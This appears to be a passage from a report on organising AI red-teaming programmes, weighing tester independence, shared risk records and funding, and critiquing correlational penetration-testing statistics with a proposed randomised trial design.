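The main objection to joint programmes is that testers will go easy on builders who share their goals and managers, or will look only for what the rules mention if they are grouped with compliance staff instead. The interviews with Chinese red teams include examples of both. Of the four arrangements, the central AI risk office is the most exposed to these problems, since one manager controls the scope, the rating and the decision. In a security-led programme, the CISO may be responsible for the defences that the testers are trying to break.

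Microsoft reports in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its AI Red Team is independent of product teams and tests high-risk systems. Product teams generally test other systems themselves, and a launch review then checks their work. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), experts who are independent of a model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators for the most advanced models. The independence of a test therefore depends on whether staff classified the product as high-risk, and a misclassification at intake could leave the builders to test their own work.

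Defenders of joint programmes reply that testers and risk officers can share a record without reporting to the same manager. This is persuasive if only the tester can change the test result, only the risk officer can change the estimate of harm, and nobody can delete either. Sinha and colleagues also recommend that both parties agree the scope in writing before a test begins. A manager who wanted to exclude document uploads halfway through would then have to request a visible change to the agreed scope.

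A shared record can put pressure on a tester, who may soften the wording knowing that the head of digital banking reads every draft. The tester can avoid this by keeping drafts private and releasing the finished report to everyone at once. The bank should also show the exact hidden text only to the people repairing the fault, because anyone else who read it could use it against the live assistant.

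Even with separate reporting lines, a tester who blocks a launch may not get the next contract if the head of digital banking pays for each test. A fixed annual budget under the chief risk officer would remove that threat. The bank should also have an outsider review the whole arrangement from time to time, since the VA's inspectors found gaps in a programme they had no part in running.

### Evidence on whether joint programmes do better

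Supporters of joint programmes are most likely to quote a figure about penetration testing in general, from Cobalt's 2026 report, for which the Cyentia Institute analysed the test data. In the report, organisations with a "programmatic" approach, defined as continuous, integrated and driven by risk, resolve 45% of critical findings in under three days, compared with 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. An organisation could meet that definition without involving its AI governance staff, so the figure is only indirect evidence about joint programmes.

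It is also a correlation. Suppose that well-funded organisations resolve 55% of critical findings within three days and all others resolve 5%, whatever kind of programme they have. If 80% of programmatic organisations are well funded, their average is:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%

If only 10% of the compliance-driven organisations are well funded, theirs is:

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

These invented shares reproduce the whole 4.5-fold gap even though the programme has no effect. Causation could also run the other way, because continuous testing is more attractive to a company that already repairs flaws quickly. A company with a backlog would mostly be paying for repeat reports of flaws it has not yet fixed.

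Another of Cobalt's comparisons is even less informative about causes. The fastest tenth of organisations take 10 days to fix half of their high-risk findings, and the slowest tenth take 249 days. Cobalt defines the two groups by their repair speed, so a large gap was inevitable. A standing programme may well help, since it gives engineers regular findings and a deadline, but these figures cannot show by how much.

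It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled or before-and-after study of joint AI programmes. In the VA case, the changes so far are better communication and work on a new reporting route. Nobody has yet shown that these changes led to fewer errors or faster repairs.

A large bank could run a trial by introducing the shared record in half of its business units, chosen at random, and comparing the share of serious findings that each group repaired or formally accepted within 30 days. If the programme raised that share from 40% to 60%, the bank would need about 100 findings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if findings within a unit tended to have the same outcome, so several banks might have to pool their results.

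The share of serious findings resolved could mislead on its own, because a good programme should also uncover more findings. If a unit used to record 20 serious findings and resolve 10, and now records 50 and resolves 20, its rate has fallen from 50% to 40% although it resolves twice as many. The trial should therefore use the same tests in every unit, so that both groups start with a similar number of flaws to find.
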